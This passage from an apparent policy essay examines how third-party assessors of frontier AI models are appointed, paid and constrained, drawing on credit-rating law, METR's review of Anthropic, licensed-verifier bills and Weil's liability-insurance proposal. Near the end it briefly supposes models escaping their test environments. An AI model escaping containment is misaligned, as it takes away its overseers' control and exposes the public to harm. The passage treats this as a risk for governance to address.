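Dodd-Frank also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits, with mixed results. One provision made them liable as experts, like accountants, for ratings that appeared in the legal documents for a new security. The three big agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities. The suspension was still in force in 2024. Raters can defeat a liability rule by refusing to cooperate if there are only a few of them and nobody can replace them, and AI has even fewer qualified assessors than the bond market.

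Other provisions did take effect, including one that made it easier for investors to sue over a careless rating. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law, using data from 2006 to 2012. Other things being equal, the odds of a bond having a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the law. If 40% of bonds were junk before, that would mean about 44% afterwards.

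Investors also reacted less to downgrades after the law. A downgrade had cut a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the law, but cut it by only 0.65% afterwards. The fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies lowered their grades to protect themselves, because a rater can get into trouble for a grade that is too generous but hardly ever for one that is too harsh. Investors noticed and discounted the downgrades. The effects were strongest in industries where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and so had more future business to protect.

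They also report that the odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. This finding is weaker than it sounds because most junk bonds don't default in any given year. Stricter grades therefore produce more false warnings almost automatically, even when the grades are right.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam later disagreed with part of this in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*. They found that downgrades became more informative after Dodd-Frank for simple bonds, such as those of companies with few lines of business, but not for complex ones. They compared the years after the law with the years before the financial crisis, and treated the crisis separately. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis, when downgrades moved prices most, in their "before" period. Part of the decline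 they found may therefore reflect the end of the crisis, although they controlled for economic conditions.

Neither result is encouraging for AI. Frontier models are much more like the complex bonds, for which the law had no measurable benefit. And if an assessor can be punished only for leniency, its safest course is to put nearly every model in a high-risk tier. A penalty for inaccurate assessments would also have to apply when an assessor overstates the risk.

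### The terms on which METR works

AI assessors currently negotiate their terms with the developer. METR published unusually full details of its terms for reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that review, METR found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion.

Anthropic and METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and on March 6 Anthropic began sharing unpublished material with a small METR team, including some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished on April 27. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. If it had removed anything, METR could have disclosed the removal.

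Even a rarely used veto makes published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose five of ten reviews are critical and developers block three of those five. Readers then see seven reviews, of which five (71%) are favourable, instead of the true 50%. The bias is worst if nobody knows that the missing reviews existed. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. It also let a critical review through, which is the best evidence that it wasn't using the veto to protect itself. But an assessor that knows about a veto may soften its draft to avoid being blocked, and outsiders can't see that. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

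METR already had better terms in its four-company exercise in early 2026. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report and no right to approve it. In return, METR shared its findings on each company privately with that company and published conclusions only about the industry as a whole.

Limited access constrains these reviews as much as the veto does. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic in 2025, METR had to assume for many claims that the company was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

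### Other ways to appoint an assessor

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. If the Trust chose the reviewer, there would be less of a conflict of interest than if managers did, because the reviewer wouldn't depend on the executives who want to release the model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, also lists the Trust, along with senior executives and the board, among the bodies whose approval matters for large advances in capability. But the power to request a review is a check on a particular report only if the Trust uses it. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time.

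The European Union's Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, the developer still chooses the evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels. It recommends the first, which is roughly the best of current practice, as the baseline for all frontier developers, and the second as the near-term goal for the leading ones. At the second level, assessors would see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole company instead of a single model.

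These levels describe how deeply an assessor has looked, but the developer may still have picked that assessor for its leniency. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate rules on independence. Assessors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between developers and assessors would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable assessor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. They say only that alternatives to payment by the developer need urgent exploration. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit from the demand that such rules would create.

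### Licensed verifiers

Some lawmakers want the state to license private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations, that would compete to check AI developers. The idea has progressed further in some places than in others.

Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting an AI law in spring 2026 that sets up a voluntary multi-year pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without giving it full immunity. In April, Virginia directed a state commission to study the idea.

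California's Senate Bill 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in the 2026 session. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

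| Arrangement | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Its own readings at the plant | Not the plant; reports go to the regulator |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, under its usual practice | Selected unpublished material | Anthropic (unused) |
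| METR's four-company exercise | Each company and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, under its usual practice | Internal models and unpublished evidence | Nobody, but companies could withhold evidence |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer's risk management | Verifiers report to federal overseers |

The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would report to the government, which would give them a better channel for bad news than METR had with Anthropic. But they would depend more on the developer for money. Gujarat's old system was much the same in both respects, since certified auditors reported to the state but the plants chose and paid them.

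### Weil's case for insurers

Weil, who expects verifiers to go easy on the developers that hire them, argues that licensing won't fix this. Supporters of the laws reply that the state can take away a lenient verifier's licence. To do that, Weil says, the state would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements, and with that expertise it would have less reason to use verifiers. Evidence from Gujarat supports Weil. The regulator there could strip auditors of their certificates, but auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant. However, the regulator had stopped paying much attention to the audits, so a more active one might do better.

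A legal shield like the one in SB 813 would add to the problem by lowering the developer's share of the expected harm, which in the earlier arithmetic makes a developer slower to escalate. A lenient certificate would then both hide the danger and weaken the developer's incentive to avoid it.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer profits from assessing risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and loses customers to rivals if it is too high. It would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. A major new training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires it to understand AI models.

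Advocates of licensed verifiers cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, as a private certifier that manufacturers pay and the public trusts. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but their customers want the tests to be strict because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Many of the people an AI model might harm, however, are neither its developer's customers nor its users.

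Weil argues that insurers don't need a long record of past losses. They covered satellite launches before any loss history existed, and they can charge more when a risk is unclear. A developer could then lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. That would reverse the incentive described earlier, in which a developer gains from a test too weak to find anything.

Insurers still make serious mistakes when their own money is at stake. Before 2008 the American insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage CDOs, and it needed a government rescue when the CDOs failed. Developers would also choose among insurers, and the lowest of several honest quotes tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. Insurers learn to correct for this when claims are frequent, but they can't learn much about it when the disasters they cover have never happened. Weil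 accepts that bearing the risk isn't enough, and calls for insurers to hold adequate capital and for developers to share the losses.

### What the verifiers' advocates can answer

Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the licensed-verifier model and backed SB 813, set out its position in June in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026). The paper predates Weil's essay but contains much of a reply to it.

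Fathom's main point is that the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the body that sets the standard should all be separate. It wants verifiers to test the models themselves with their own methods, instead of confirming that a developer followed its own procedures. It also supports rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and financial independence, and criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors without such protections. In a framework published in June, Anthropic calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, so at least one developer has accepted in principle the part of the Gujarat reform that is easiest to copy.

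Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. Weil objects mostly to verifiers that compete for developers' business, so much of that objection would disappear if a public body assigned the verifier for catastrophic risks and paid it from a pool.

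A verifier can also act before anyone files an insurance claim. Under the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general, who could ask a court to stop the developer. An insurer can cancel a policy or raise the premium before a disaster, but its incentive to do so depends on how much the disaster would cost it.

### Catastrophes too large to insure

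An insurer's losses are capped at the amount of cover it sells. Suppose a developer must buy $10 billion of cover, its premium tracks the risk perfectly, and escalating a model costs $0.5 billion. The insurer pays $10 billion for any disaster of that size or larger, so the premium makes escalation worthwhile once the chance that the model is over the threshold reaches 0.5/10, or 5%.

| Harm if the model is over the threshold | Society's cut-off | Insured developer's cut-off |
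|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 5% |

Insurance aligns the developer's interest with society's for the smallest of these disasters but leaves a hundredfold gap for the largest. Weil acknowledges that for extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate Weil uses, far more than private insurers could pay.

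This limit matters a great deal for risk tiers because they mainly concern extreme harm. The financial threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm is far above the $10 billion of cover in the example. An insurer's price would mostly reflect the risk of chatbot errors and ordinary security failures, so it would be least useful for judging whether a model belongs in a higher tier.

Weil replies that many precautions, such as tighter security and better containment, prevent small losses as well as large ones, so an insurer would demand them anyway. This is persuasive for hacking and for models that escape their test environments, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved failures that could also contribute to something much worse. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks advice on making a pathogen annoys some customers and prevents very few ordinary claims.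 An insurer with capped losses would have little reason to insist on it.

Weil suggests several additions for the largest risks. One would make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. If that raised the money at stake from $10 billion to $100 billion, and premiums or contributions reflected each developer's risk, the cut-off in the example would fall from 5% to 0.5%. Another is a public backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, which would help compensate victims but wouldn't make a developer or its insurer more careful, because the government would provide the extra money.

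Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. This has the same difficulty as licensing, since someone in government would have to judge whether an assessment of a catastrophe that hasn't happened was false. For these risks, the insurance plan still needs a competent public body, which would also have to decide whether to let developers pick the experts it relies on.

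The most promising addition may be punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If they also carry a 1% yearly chance of a near miss that a court could recognise, damages of $10 billion per near miss would cost the developer the same amount on average, and a large developer or its insurer might be able to pay them. Such damages could deter developers before a catastrophe happened, but they would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Courts would therefore need evidence from people who had access to the developer's systems and didn't depend on the developer for their next contract.
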